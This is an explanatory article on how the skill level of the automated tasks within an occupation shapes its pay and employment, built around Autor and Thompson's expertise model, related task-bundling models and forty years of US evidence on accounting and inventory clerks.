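# How differences in skill within an occupation decide whether automation raises or lowers its employment and pay

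## What does it mean for one occupation to contain several levels of skill?

Automation is the transfer of a task from a worker to a machine or to software. For a long time, labour economists studying its effects on an occupation's employment and pay asked mainly how many of the occupation's tasks a machine could do. *Expertise*, a 2025 paper by the MIT economists Autor and Thompson, examines which tasks are automated. Few office jobs consist of one kind of work. A bookkeeper, for example, types in invoices and also finds out why the ledger and the bank statement don't match. If software takes over the typing, the remaining job is harder and fewer people can do it. If software takes over the investigation of mismatches, the remaining job is easier and more people can do it. Employment and pay can therefore move in opposite directions.

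Clerks, assistants, advisors and auditors all do this kind of mixed work. Each group is an occupation family, a set of related jobs that share a title or function but differ in rank and skill.

### Four job ladders

Entry-level accounting clerks record the date, type and amount of each transaction, add up accounts and calculate interest charges, according to *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a page in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations. More advanced clerks balance billing vouchers and check that account data are complete. Auditing clerks check figures and documents. They may correct a small error, such as a miscopied number, but they typically pass a major discrepancy to senior staff, who decide what it means.

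The US civil service turned steps like these into pay grades. In the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Grade Level Guide for Clerical and Assistance Work* (1989), an office aid at the lowest grade puts pamphlets into envelopes and sticks on printed labels. Four grades up, an aid to customs inspectors matches entry permits to bills of lading and picks out shipments that may involve fraud or smuggling. At the seventh and highest grade in the guide, an assistant advises the manager of a field office on budgeting and purchasing, often in situations that the written guidelines do not cover. None of these people supervises anyone, and their grades differ in how much of the work the rules settle in advance.

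Legal assistants, or paralegals, are a good example of the second family. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists simple tasks, such as telephoning witnesses to schedule interviews and keeping documents in order, alongside legal research and drafting contracts. An assistant may work on a case from beginning to end in a small firm but handle only one phase of it in a larger one, so the level of a legal assistant's work depends on the employer as well as on experience.

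A trainee financial advisor fills in account forms and gathers facts about a client's income and plans. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Personal Financial Advisors*, new advisors train for more than a year under senior ones, learning to build a client network and an investment portfolio. The most skilled advisors handle cases that no standard product fits, such as a retirement complicated by the sale of a family business. The Bureau's forecasters think AI tools may dampen demand for advisors but expect many customers to keep relying on people for complex and specialised advice.

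Auditors have the most formal ladder. The *CPA firm competency model* (2025), from the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, lists five roles: associate, senior, manager, senior manager or director, and partner. Associates do much of the basic testing of transactions and documents. Seniors lead the fieldwork, review the team's work and help to assess risk, according to *Learning Pathways*, a careers guide from the NJCPA in New Jersey. According to MyEducator's textbook chapter *Legal and Organizational Structure of the Firm*, managers have five to ten years' experience and plan the audit procedures, while partners have more than ten years' experience, make the high-level judgements, negotiate with clients and are responsible for the audit as a whole. Work is also divided by the difficulty of the client. At Audit New Zealand, a public audit body, senior auditors lead the audits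 of lower-risk organisations and assistant managers take on the larger, more complex ones, according to its *Your career progression*.

Pay varies widely within each of these occupations. The figures below are for the United States in 2025. Those for auditors and legal assistants come from the *Accountants and Auditors* and *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* pages of O*NET OnLine, a public database of occupations, and the others come from the handbook.

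| Occupation | Lowest-paid tenth earn less than | Median | Highest-paid tenth earn more than | Top figure divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | $36,000 | $50,670 | $74,550 | 2.1 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | $44,740 | $62,890 | $101,500 | 2.3 |
| Accountants and auditors | $56,020 | $83,680 | $144,090 | 2.6 |
| Personal financial advisors | $50,190 | $105,070 | $357,020 | 7.1 |

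These gaps are at best a rough guide to skill. Pay also varies with location, industry and performance, and the advisors' figures include commissions, so having wealthy clients can raise their pay as much as good judgement does. The occupations overlap in pay too, with the best-paid tenth of clerks earning more than the worst-paid quarter of accountants and auditors, who make $67,020 or less.

### Tasks, ranks and titles

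"Levels of skill" can refer to quite different things, and a good deal of confusion about automation comes from mixing them up.

One way an occupation can contain several levels of skill is that its tasks differ in how much skill they require. A task is a single piece of work, such as reconciling a bank statement, and an occupation is a set of tasks. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists reconciling discrepancies, filing and answering the telephone among the job's core tasks. Employers cannot always separate the easy tasks from the hard ones. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel expenses. Most professionals file their own claims, although the work is far below their training, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

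Work also varies by rank within a profession. An audit associate and a partner, for example, spend their days on largely different tasks. But rank is an unreliable guide to how difficult a particular task is. When a federal employee appealed for a higher grade and pointed out that higher-graded colleagues did some of the same tasks, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management replied that this was irrelevant. Senior staff often do lower-graded work for practical reasons, which doesn't make the work any harder.

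Some occupations have similar names but are separate. An auditing clerk checks that figures add up and are coded correctly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, an external auditor reviews a client's financial statements and informs investors and regulators that the statements contain no material misstatements. Auditors typically need a bachelor's degree and clerks do not, and the median auditor or accountant earns $33,000 a year more than the median clerk. Some clerks become auditors after gaining experience and more education.

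If a firm's audit department stops hiring associates, its mix of ranks changes, but no task becomes harder or easier. If software takes over the associates' document checks, the tasks done by staff change. Both events raise the department's average pay, and a payroll total doesn't show which one happened.

There is some direct evidence that the mix of tasks matters for pay even among people in the same occupation. In *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides that shares the paper's title, Autor and Thompson (2026) used a 2008 survey in which 1,295 American workers described their duties in their own words. They scored each description for the expertise it implied. Across all workers, each extra point was associated with about 2.3% higher pay. Among workers in the same detailed occupation, the figure was about 0.7% after adjusting for demographic differences. Adjusting for education and experience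 as well reduced it to 0.55%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Most of the link therefore reflects differences between occupations, though a modest part seems to remain within them. Some descriptions were as short as "dumping trash", which probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

### Expertise, routine work and exposure

Expertise is the ability to do tasks that need training or experience and that many workers cannot do. Autor and Thompson add that it earns money only if it is scarce and serves a goal with market value. In their example, crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep moving traffic from hitting people, but most adults could take over a guard's job immediately. The median guard earns $36,370 a year, and the median controller earns $137,380.

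A task is expert if it needs more expertise than the average task in the same occupation, and inexpert if it needs less. Reconciling a bank statement is therefore an expert task for someone who mostly enters data but an inexpert one for an auditor.

A routine task follows explicit rules, so a programmer can write it as a computer program, but it can still require training. For example, a person has to learn a formula to work out interest charges. Greeting a customer takes no formal training, yet Autor and Thompson place such generic tasks at the limit of what machines can do even now. Working unsupervised does not prove expertise either. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management cautioned its graders that an employee may appear independent simply because the procedure leaves nothing to decide.

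Augmentation is the use of a tool that makes a worker more productive at a task the worker still does. A spreadsheet can both automate and augment a clerk's work by doing the addition and helping the clerk find errors sooner. Exposure is the extent to which a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it.

### How demand and supply set employment and pay

Labour demand is the number of workers employers want at each wage. Labour supply is the number of people able and willing to do the job at each wage. Pay tends to settle at the wage where the two are equal.

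In an invented town, employers would hire 200 clerks if clerks cost nothing, and five fewer for every dollar of hourly pay. Five qualified people want the work for every dollar of hourly pay offered. At $20 an hour, employers want 100 clerks and 100 people want the work. The table shows the new balance of pay and employment after a change in demand or supply.

| Change | Hourly pay | Clerks employed |
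|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 100 |
| Employers want 40 fewer clerks at every wage | $16 | 80 |
| Employers want 40 more clerks at every wage | $24 | 120 |
| 40 fewer qualified people come forward at every wage | $24 | 80 |
| 40 more qualified people come forward at every wage | $16 | 120 |

A shift in demand moves employment and pay in the same direction, while a shift in supply moves them in opposite directions. If employers need fewer clerks, the clerks compete for the remaining jobs, pay drops, and some of them leave for other work. If fewer people qualify, employers bid against one another for those who do, and they hire fewer at the higher wage. Either shift leaves the town with 80 clerks, so we can tell which one took place only by looking at the wage.

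### Three older accounts and a puzzle

Under the human capital account, each skill has one price, so people who use the same skill in similar activities should earn the same for it, whatever their job title. Autor and Thompson associate this view with a 1992 paper by the economists Katz and Murphy. Cheap software that does bookkeeping arithmetic reduces the demand for people who can do it, which probably lowers pay for all of them.

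The task model, which Autor, Levy and Murnane set out in 2003 and Acemoglu and Restrepo later extended, analyses work as a set of tasks. When machines take over some tasks, demand for labour falls, which is the displacement effect. Output per worker also rises, and the resulting change in labour demand is the productivity effect. Whether this second effect raises or lowers demand for labour depends on how buyers respond to a lower price. Suppose software lets one clerk reconcile twice as many accounts in a day. If clients want the same number of accounts reconciled, employers need only half as many clerks. If the lower price leads clients to order three times as many, employers need 50% more clerks than before.

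Official forecasts use this kind of reasoning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects automation of routine tasks to shift clerks towards analysis and advice, and it projects that their number will fall 6% by 2035. It expects much the same change in the work of accountants and auditors, but in a forecast made a year earlier it projected that their number would grow 5% by 2034. It attributes that growth mostly to conditions outside the job: a growing economy, more international business and complicated tax rules.

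Exposure scores are the simplest of the three. Researchers rate each occupation by the share of its tasks that a technology could do, and many treat a high score as a forecast of falling demand. Frey and Osborne's well-known estimate was that 47% of American employment had a high probability of computerisation. Autor and Thompson complain that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, supports the complaint, finding it unclear whether exposure helps or harms workers. The usual scores measure whether automation is feasible and leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether anyone adopts it.

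All three accounts leave out whether the routine tasks were the hard part of the job or the easy part. Under each of them, two occupations with the same amount of routine work, such as accounting clerks and inventory clerks, should fare alike when computers arrive, other things being equal. Automation also works through demand in all three, so an occupation that loses jobs to it should lose pay as well.

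The first half of that prediction has held up well. Autor and Thompson cite a long line of studies finding that employment in occupations heavy in routine tasks has shrunk substantially across the industrialised countries over four decades. They cite nearly as many papers reporting that pay in those occupations has not consistently fallen. A strong productivity effect does not explain why employment fell without a consistent fall in pay, because enough extra demand to keep pay up should have kept employment up too. A composition effect might explain part of it, since average pay rises when the lowest-paid workers leave first, even if nobody gets a raise. In the invented town, fewer jobs at higher pay meant that fewer people were qualified, but automation cannot reduce the number of qualified people in any of the three accounts.

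## How can the same automation raise pay in one job and lower it in another?

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by allowing automation to change who qualifies for a job. They compare two kinds of clerk. Computers took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problems that take training to solve. Inventory clerks also lost routine work, such as computing prices and flagging items below the government support price, but that was the hard part of their job. The work left to them was mostly counting, stocking and weighing, which far more people can do. Relative to the economy as a whole, they therefore expect pay to rise and employment to fall among accounting clerks, and the opposite among inventory clerks.

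In their lecture slides, Autor and Thompson imagine an occupation in which machines take over 25% of the tasks. An exposure score would be 25% whichever tasks those are, and output per worker would rise either way. If machines take over the expert tasks, employment rises and pay stays level or falls. If they take over the inexpert tasks, pay rises and employment stays level or falls.

### Building the model

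In the formal model, workers are spread evenly along a scale of expertise from 0 to 1, and expert tasks lie on the same scale. A worker at 0.5 can do every task up to 0.5 and none above it. Autor and Thompson call this hierarchical expertise. For example, an accountant can do a filing clerk's work, but not vice versa.

Every occupation also contains generic tasks, such as greeting customers. Any worker can do these, and machines cannot.

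Each occupation's number, φ (phi), is the number of its hardest task. Occupation 0.6, for example, contains all the expert tasks from 0 up to 0.6, plus generic work. The amount of generic work is θ(1 − φ), where θ (theta) is a fixed number above 1. More expert occupations therefore contain less generic work.

Task bundling is the requirement that one worker do all of a job's remaining tasks after automation. In the model, a worker who can do only nine-tenths of those tasks produces nothing, and a worker with far more expertise than the job needs produces no more than one who barely qualifies.

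The automation frontier, I, is a single number that describes the state of technology. Machines can do every expert task from 0 up to I, so as I rises, they take over harder tasks. An occupation still has some expert tasks for people to do if its φ is above I. Once I reaches φ, only generic tasks are left, so anyone can do the job.

Output per worker follows a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which each input has a fixed share of the revenue. The share that goes to machines, α (alpha), is:

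α = min(φ, I) / (θ(1 − φ) + φ)

The top of the fraction is the amount of work that machines do. The bottom is all the work in the occupation. If machines do a quarter of the work, their owners receive a quarter of the revenue and workers receive the rest. Output per worker is then:

output = (1/(1 − α))^(1 − α) × (ηk/α)^α

Here k is the amount of machinery per worker and η (eta) is the machinery's productivity relative to labour. A 1% increase in machinery raises output by α%, so productive machines help an occupation more if they do more of its work.

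Finally, consumers buy a mix of what all the occupations produce. The elasticity of substitution, λ (lambda), measures how readily they switch towards whatever becomes cheaper. Autor and Thompson assume that λ is above 1, so total spending on an occupation's output rises when its price falls. With λ = 4, the value in their charts, a 10% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 52% and total spending on it by about 37%.

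They also hold the total amounts of labour and machinery fixed. According to the slides, if firms could obtain unlimited machinery at a constant price, all the benefits of automation would eventually go to workers, and that result would be uninteresting.

### Two occupations, one advance in technology

Suppose θ is 1.5 and the frontier moves from 0.3 to 0.5. If one unit on the scale stands for 100 tasks, the work in occupations 0.6 and 0.4 changes as follows.

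| Occupation and frontier | Generic tasks | Tasks machines do | Expert tasks people do | Machines' share of revenue (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, with I at 0.3 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 0.6, with I at 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.42 |
| 0.4, with I at 0.3 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 0.23 |
| 0.4, with I at 0.5 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 0.31 |

In the model, occupation 0.6 fares better than occupation 0.4, even though it loses twice as many tasks. The next table uses the values behind Autor and Thompson's charts: λ = 4, machines 15 times as productive as labour, and one unit each of labour and machinery. Pay is in units of consumption.

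| Frontier (I) | Pay in occupation 0.6 | Pay in occupation 0.4 | Pay for generic work | Employment in 0.6 | Employment in 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.60 | 2.45 | 1.81 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Just below 0.4 | 3.16 | 2.92 | 2.07 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

At first both occupations gain, because machines do their easier tasks and each worker produces more. When the frontier reaches 0.4, machines take over the last expert task in occupation 0.4. Workers move in from lower-paid jobs, nearly tripling its workforce, and its pay drops by 29% to the rate for generic work. Pay then recovers as the economy becomes more productive, but ends 6% below where it started.

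Pay in occupation 0.6 rises by 41%, even though automation reduces workers' share of its revenue from 75% to 58% (the displacement effect). Lower prices attract so many buyers that revenue per worker rises by about 81% (the productivity effect), which more than offsets the smaller share.

Automation can leave two workers doing the same job for the same pay, even though it raised one's pay and cut the other's. A worker who always did generic work now earns 2.31 instead of 1.81. A worker who had trained up to level 0.4 used to earn 2.45 and now earns 2.31, like everyone else without useful expertise. Autor and Thompson prove that, in their model, automation always raises total output and always leaves somebody worse off.

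They generalize these results in three propositions. In Proposition 1, workers whose expertise is above the frontier take the most demanding job they can do, and everyone else spreads across the generic occupations until pay there is equal. This holds because pay never falls as the required expertise rises; if it did, the experts would take the easier job. In Proposition 2, pay jumps at the frontier, so an occupation with even one expert task left pays distinctly more than one with none. In Proposition 3, further automation raises pay in every occupation, except that an occupation's pay drops at the moment the frontier passes its hardest task.

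Under Corollary 2, employment rises suddenly when an occupation loses its last expert task. Under Corollary 3, employment is constant before that point and shrinks gradually afterwards, as workers move to occupations that have lost their expert tasks more recently and make better use of machines. This is why employment in occupation 0.4 falls back from 2.9 to 1.7.

In the model, every occupation pays the same when there is no automation, because experts are as numerous as other workers and nothing makes their work more productive. All of the extra pay for expertise comes from machines doing the easier tasks around it. In real labour markets, people also demand higher pay to make up for years of training, so the model explains changes in pay better than levels of pay.

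### Why would employment fall?

Employment in occupation 0.6 stays at 1.0 throughout and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up. The model therefore does not explain why an occupation that lost its simple tasks would employ fewer people than before.

In Autor and Thompson's formal model, the hardest task alone decides who qualifies for a job, so the same people qualify after machines take over easier tasks. This differs from their verbal description in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), where they write that automating the simple tasks "winnows out less expert workers". In the model, nobody is winnowed out because the less expert workers never qualified.

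The two accounts differ because the model uses the highest expertise an occupation requires, while the data contain the average across its tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this substitution in a footnote. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) connects the two measures with a power mean, in which a parameter, ρ (rho), sets how much the harder tasks count. At ρ = 1 the entry requirement is the ordinary average, and as ρ grows it approaches the requirement of the single hardest task.

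Take an invented clerk's job with four equally important tasks that need 2, 4, 6 and 12 months of training.

| Tasks people still do | Requirement at ρ = 1 (average) | Requirement at ρ = 2 | Requirement of the hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 6.0 months | 7.1 months | 12 months |
| All except the 2-month task | 7.3 months | 8.1 months | 12 months |
| All except the 12-month task | 4.0 months | 4.3 months | 6 months |

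Removing the hardest task makes the job easier to enter under every rule, while removing the easiest makes it harder to enter only if tasks other than the hardest count. Hosseini and Lichtinger think the strict maximum, under which only the hardest task counts, is probably too rigid, because in practice workers can make up for weakness in one task with strength in another. For example, a clerk who is fast and accurate at data entry but poor at tracing errors may be worth employing until software does the data entry.

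That makes the winnowing plausible, but it requires tasks to be bundled more loosely than in the formal model, where a worker who fails at any task produces nothing. The theory therefore supports the prediction for inventory clerks more strongly than the prediction for accounting clerks.

Employment could also fall because demand is saturated, as in the earlier example of clients who want no more accounts reconciled than before. Autor and Thompson concede in another footnote that this is a plausible alternative explanation, but they rule it out by assuming that λ is above 1. They chose that assumption to make their main result starker, since it shows that automation can reduce experts' pay even when demand for the product responds strongly.

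Hosseini and Lichtinger's version of the model is useful for comparing these explanations, because it separates the gain in productivity from the change in the number of qualified workers. For small changes:

change in pay ≈ ((σ − 1)g − s) / (σ + ε)

change in employment ≈ ((σ − 1)εg + σs) / (σ + ε)

Here g is the percentage gain in output per worker, and s is the number of newly qualified workers who would take the job at current pay, as a percentage of current employment. σ (sigma) has the same role as λ, and ε (epsilon) measures how many more workers are willing to take the job when pay rises. Hosseini and Lichtinger also assume that σ is above 1, but the algebra works below 1 too.

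Suppose g is 10% and ε is 1. The table compares a market where demand responds strongly to price (σ = 2) with one close to saturation (σ = 0.5).

| Workers available at current pay | Pay, responsive demand | Employment, responsive demand | Pay, near saturation | Employment, near saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +3.3% | +3.3% | −3.3% | −3.3% |
| 15% more | −1.7% | +13.3% | −13.3% | +1.7% |
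| 15% fewer | +8.3% | −6.7% | +6.7% | −8.3% |

Saturated demand on its own reduces both employment and pay, so it can explain why an occupation shrinks but not why the people who remain would earn more. In both markets, pay rises while employment falls only if fewer people qualify. A possible exception is a composition effect, in which average pay rises because the mix of workers changes. Demand could also become saturated while fewer people qualify, which would reduce employment more than either would alone.

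Automation can also raise pay by giving workers more time. Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that workers who no longer have to do the simple tasks can do the remaining ones better. A lawyer freed from document review, for example, can take more care over strategy. Better work on a step is worth a lot if doing that step badly would spoil the whole product. The extra time makes each worker more valuable, so it should support employment as well as pay. It is therefore a poor explanation for the loss of clerks' jobs.

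### Tools that make a hard task easier

In Autor and Thompson's model, a job opens to more people only when a machine completely takes over its hardest task. Hosseini and Lichtinger add a form of augmentation that reduces the expertise a task requires. They suggest that generative AI could enable paralegals to produce parts of documents that used to require an attorney. Attorneys would then face more competition even though no machine had taken over any of their tasks.

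Lowering an occupation's entry requirements increases competition more when many people were just short of qualifying. Autor and Thompson assume equal numbers of workers at every level of expertise, but Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that very few workers come close to meeting the requirements of the most expert occupations, so even a large reduction in those requirements lets in few newcomers. In their simulation of generative AI, lower entry requirements narrow pay gaps between occupations, but productivity gains widen them by more. They used a language model to rate how much AI reduces the expertise each task needs, and they warn that such ratings are hard to validate.

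A single scale of expertise also makes changing jobs look too easy. It implies that a surgeon could become a paralegal without retraining, because surgery ranks higher. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore built a second version with a separate retraining time for each pair of occupations, in which a nurse can move into medicine much more easily than into law. When AI shortens these retraining times, about 80% of the long-run effect on pay gaps occurs within nine years. Pay in a newly opened occupation would then fall gradually over years, without a sudden drop like the 29% in the worked example.

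### Can the firm split the job?

Autor and Thompson regard the bundling of tasks as self-evidently plausible and do not model why it happens. They suggest that bundling reduces the need for communication, or that some tasks have to happen in the same place or at the same time. These reasons are convincing for a traveller's own expense claims, but less so for much clerical work, where one person can type in the invoices and another can reconcile the accounts.

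If ten clerks at a firm each spend half the week on data entry and half on reconciliation, software that takes over the data entry makes the job more expert, because whoever stays has to be good at reconciliation. If the firm had already split the work between five data-entry clerks and five reconcilers, the same software would eliminate the five data-entry jobs. The reconcilers would do exactly what they did before, and their job would be no harder to enter. Average pay among the firm's clerks would still rise, but only because the lower-paid data-entry clerks would no longer be counted in the average.

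The prediction for inventory clerks also fails if the job is split in two. If specialists compute the prices and other people count the stock, software that computes prices replaces the specialists. Anyone could already get a job counting stock, so the software doesn't open that work to new people. Total employment across the two jobs falls, whereas Autor and Thompson's model predicts a rise.

Firms decide whether to split jobs partly on cost. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, builds a model in which a job's wage depends on its most expert task. A firm pays expert rates for simple work if an expert also does the simple tasks, but if someone else does them, the next person has to reconstruct what has happened so far.

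Suppose an accountant earns $60 an hour, a junior clerk earns $25, and each case includes an hour of simple work. That work costs the firm $60 if the accountant does it. Giving it to the clerk costs $25, plus $1 for every minute the accountant then spends catching up on the case. Splitting the job therefore saves money if catching up takes less than 35 minutes. If it takes 50 minutes, the accountant keeps the simple work. An AI tool that summarises the file and cuts that time to 20 minutes would make a separate junior post worthwhile, even though the tool has not taken over any of the accountant's tasks.

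In Gans's model, automation can either split a job or widen it. The job tends to split if the machine has standardised interfaces, so that anyone can pick up its output. It tends to widen if running the machine requires knowledge of the particular case, at least when the job is not the most expert one and the number of jobs stays the same. Gans also finds that bundling can protect the top job while the less expert role that used to include the automated task disappears. In an audit firm, for example, managers could keep their posts while associates lose theirs.

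In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) focus on the cost of separating a job's tasks. In their model a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person does the other. When the tasks are easy to separate, which the paper calls a weak bundle, AI takes over one task and the human job narrows. Workers can then lose out if demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic. In a strong bundle, the tasks are hard to separate, so AI improves the work but the person still does the whole job and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

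This differs from Autor and Thompson's explanation of why some workers do well, because a strong bundle protects a job whether or not the remaining tasks are hard. An office manager whose tasks depend on knowing everyone in the building might be safe without much formal expertise, while a highly trained specialist with one self-contained task might not be. British Progress argues in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that displacement depends on whether doing the tasks together is worth more than automating one of them.

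A job's rank may affect how tightly its tasks are bundled. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports that Garicano counts a junior lawyer's work on a routine contract clause among the single, easily checked tasks that AI can already do alone. A store manager's decisions are harder to separate from the social and physical work around them. If junior jobs more often consist of separable tasks, Autor and Thompson's model will fit senior jobs better, and the older account, in which automation displaces workers, will fit junior ones better.

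Direct evidence on how AI changes bundles of tasks is still scarce. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint project between the freelance marketplace Upwork and OpenAI, studied job postings on Upwork. Postings that involved AI asked for slightly more tasks than others, and they more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same month and category of work. These results suggest that jobs are getting broader, with little sign that they are being split up. But the postings being compared are for different projects, and a client who wants AI built into an application is probably buying something more complicated. Freelance projects are also much easier to redefine than a salaried clerk's job.

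The effect of automation is harder to measure when employers also change which tasks belong to a job. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. If AI reads the images, the hospital might add supervision of the AI to the radiologist's job or give that work to a separate specialist. The radiologist's pay could then depend on a skill that hardly mattered before. A study that compares radiologists' pay before and after, as if the job still consisted of the same tasks, would mix the effect of the software with that of the hospital's decision.

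## Do forty years of data on clerks and other occupations show this pattern?

The data broadly show this pattern for pay, but less clearly for employment. Between 1980 and 2018, American occupations that lost their simpler tasks tended to gain pay and lose jobs relative to others, while those that lost their harder tasks tended to do the opposite. The link is loose, though, and the employment result depends partly on which occupations the researchers leave out. It is also uncertain how much of the extra pay went to people already in those jobs.

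### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson took employment and hourly pay from the 1980 census and a large 2018 census survey. They count bookkeepers and auditing clerks as accounting clerks, and they adjust pay for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks' hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
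| Inventory clerks employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks' hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980 the average inventory clerk earned 9% more than the average accounting clerk. By 2018 the inventory clerk earned 32% less.

The theory predicts pay relative to the rest of the economy, and the accounting clerks' gain is much smaller by that measure. Average pay across the workforce grew by about 6% a decade, or roughly 25% over the period. Accounting clerks' pay therefore rose by about 11% relative to the average, and inventory clerks' pay fell by about 30%.

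It is unclear which of the clerks' tasks were hard. *Expertise* lists reconciling bank statements and identifying discrepancies among the routine work that computers took over from accounting clerks. In their later essay, Autor and Thompson write that software removed filing and basic arithmetic but left complex reconciliation to people. These accounts can both be true if software resolved the ordinary discrepancies and left the difficult ones to people. Still, it is easy to classify tasks as hard or simple once you know what happened to pay.

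The number of inventory clerks also grew for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of their work. According to the essay, online shopping created a great deal of warehouse work, and Amazon, which helped pioneer the inventory systems that simplified the job, became the second-largest private employer in the United States. This extra demand explains the growth in jobs but not the fall in average pay, which required either that the number of people available for the work grow even faster than demand or that the mix of people doing it change.

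Lower requirements are only one possible reason for that. Autor and Thompson cite a finding by Acemoglu and Restrepo that workers displaced from routine jobs mainly push down the pay of less educated workers. Former factory workers looking for jobs that need little training could have increased employment and reduced pay in stockrooms even if the work there had stayed the same. Comparing two occupations can't separate these explanations.

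Thompson's example of taxi drivers, in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, has the same weakness. Satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets less valuable, and there are now many more drivers, earning less. But ride-hailing apps also let people drive without a taxi licence, which would have had much the same effect on employment and pay.

### Scoring expertise by the rarity of words

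To test the idea on all occupations without deciding for themselves which tasks were hard, Autor and Thompson score the words in each task's description. They assume that people who often deal with a specialised idea coin a word for it, and that outsiders seldom come across that word. A word therefore counts as expert if it is rare in general reading and appears mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually appears in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts as less expert because it appears in writing on many subjects.

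The scores come from a 1995 guide for educators that covers about 140,000 words in 60,000 samples of school and college reading. The guide gives each word an index:

index = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

U is the word's frequency, adjusted for how evenly the word is spread across subjects. Ten points on the index correspond to a tenfold difference in U. "Color" has an index of 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100, so a higher number means more expertise. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks. Autor and Thompson express the result in standard deviations (σ), a measure of how widely occupations differ. Electricians average 0.91σ across 1980 and 2018, and bank tellers average −0.66σ, where zero is the average worker's occupation in 1980.

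The task descriptions come from two official catalogues, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 O*NET. The catalogues describe the same work in different words, so Autor and Thompson matched tasks by meaning. They used text embeddings, in which a language model turns each description into a list of numbers and similar meanings produce similar lists. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was similar enough to it, and a 2018 task as added if no 1977 task was. They chose the cut-off for similarity after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

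File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards. Tasks like this made up 13% of their 1977 task list and scored well below the rest, so losing them raised the job's average by 0.23σ. But file clerks also started typing file numbers and document codes into computers. This new task scored very low and reduced the average by 0.28σ. Computers caused both changes, and the net effect was close to zero.

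Expertise, as measured by word rarity, predicts pay. In 1980, an occupation with one standard deviation more expertise paid about 18% more, and by 2018 the difference was 36%. Much of this reflects education. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees lowers the figures to about 15% and 19%.

The measure also misclassifies some words, such as "mop", which looked like an expert word because it seldom appears in textbooks. Autor and Thompson limit such errors with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. Skilled work described in plain language is harder to score correctly. Among managers and executives, occupations with higher scores pay less, apparently because the catalogue describes their work in phrases such as "prepare plans".

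Autor and Thompson suspect that vague task descriptions matter less when they compare an occupation with its own past, since the vagueness affects both dates. That helps only if the tasks stay similar. If an audit manager's job comes to involve more negotiation and judgement, and the catalogue describes these in everyday words, the job will appear to have lost expertise. The measure is therefore probably better suited to clerks than to senior auditors or senior financial advisers.

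### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then compared changes in expertise with changes in pay and employment across 303 occupations. They also counted tasks to test the older task model alongside their own. The estimates below compare occupations within the same broad group, such as clerical or production work. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

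| Change in the occupation per decade | Associated change in pay | Associated change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1σ, same number of tasks | +1.8% (0.8 to 2.7) | −5.1% (−9.0 to −1.2) |
| Number of tasks rises by 10%, same expertise | +3.3% (0.9 to 5.8) | +14% (4 to 25) |

Extra tasks therefore look like a rise in demand for labour, and extra expertise looks like a fall in its supply. An occupation whose expertise rose by 0.1σ every decade from 1980 to 2018 would have ended with about 7% higher pay and 18% fewer workers than a similar one whose expertise did not change.

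That would be a big shift in expertise for these data. Clerical work, the broad group with the largest rise, gained only about 0.03σ a decade. On their own, changes in expertise also explain only about 4% of the variation in pay growth across occupations and 2% of the variation in employment growth. The two clerks are much more extreme than the average case.

The clerical group as a whole doesn't fit the pattern very well either. It became more expert and its share of employment shrank, as expected, but its pay grew by about 4% a decade, compared with 6% for all workers. The regressions compare occupations only with others in the same group, so they can show which clerical occupations did better than others, but not why clerical pay as a whole grew more slowly than average.

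Automation removes tasks, so it helps to separate the effects of removing tasks from those of adding them. When removing tasks raised an occupation's expertise by 0.1σ, its pay rose by about 1.5% and its employment fell by about 7%. Additions that raised expertise were also associated with higher pay, but the estimate for employment is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. These employment estimates exclude four occupations that shrank dramatically.

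### Where routine tasks were the hard part

The causation could run the other way. An occupation that starts paying well may attract more capable people, and employers may then give them harder work. Autor and Thompson therefore also tried to predict the changes from what each job was like in 1977.

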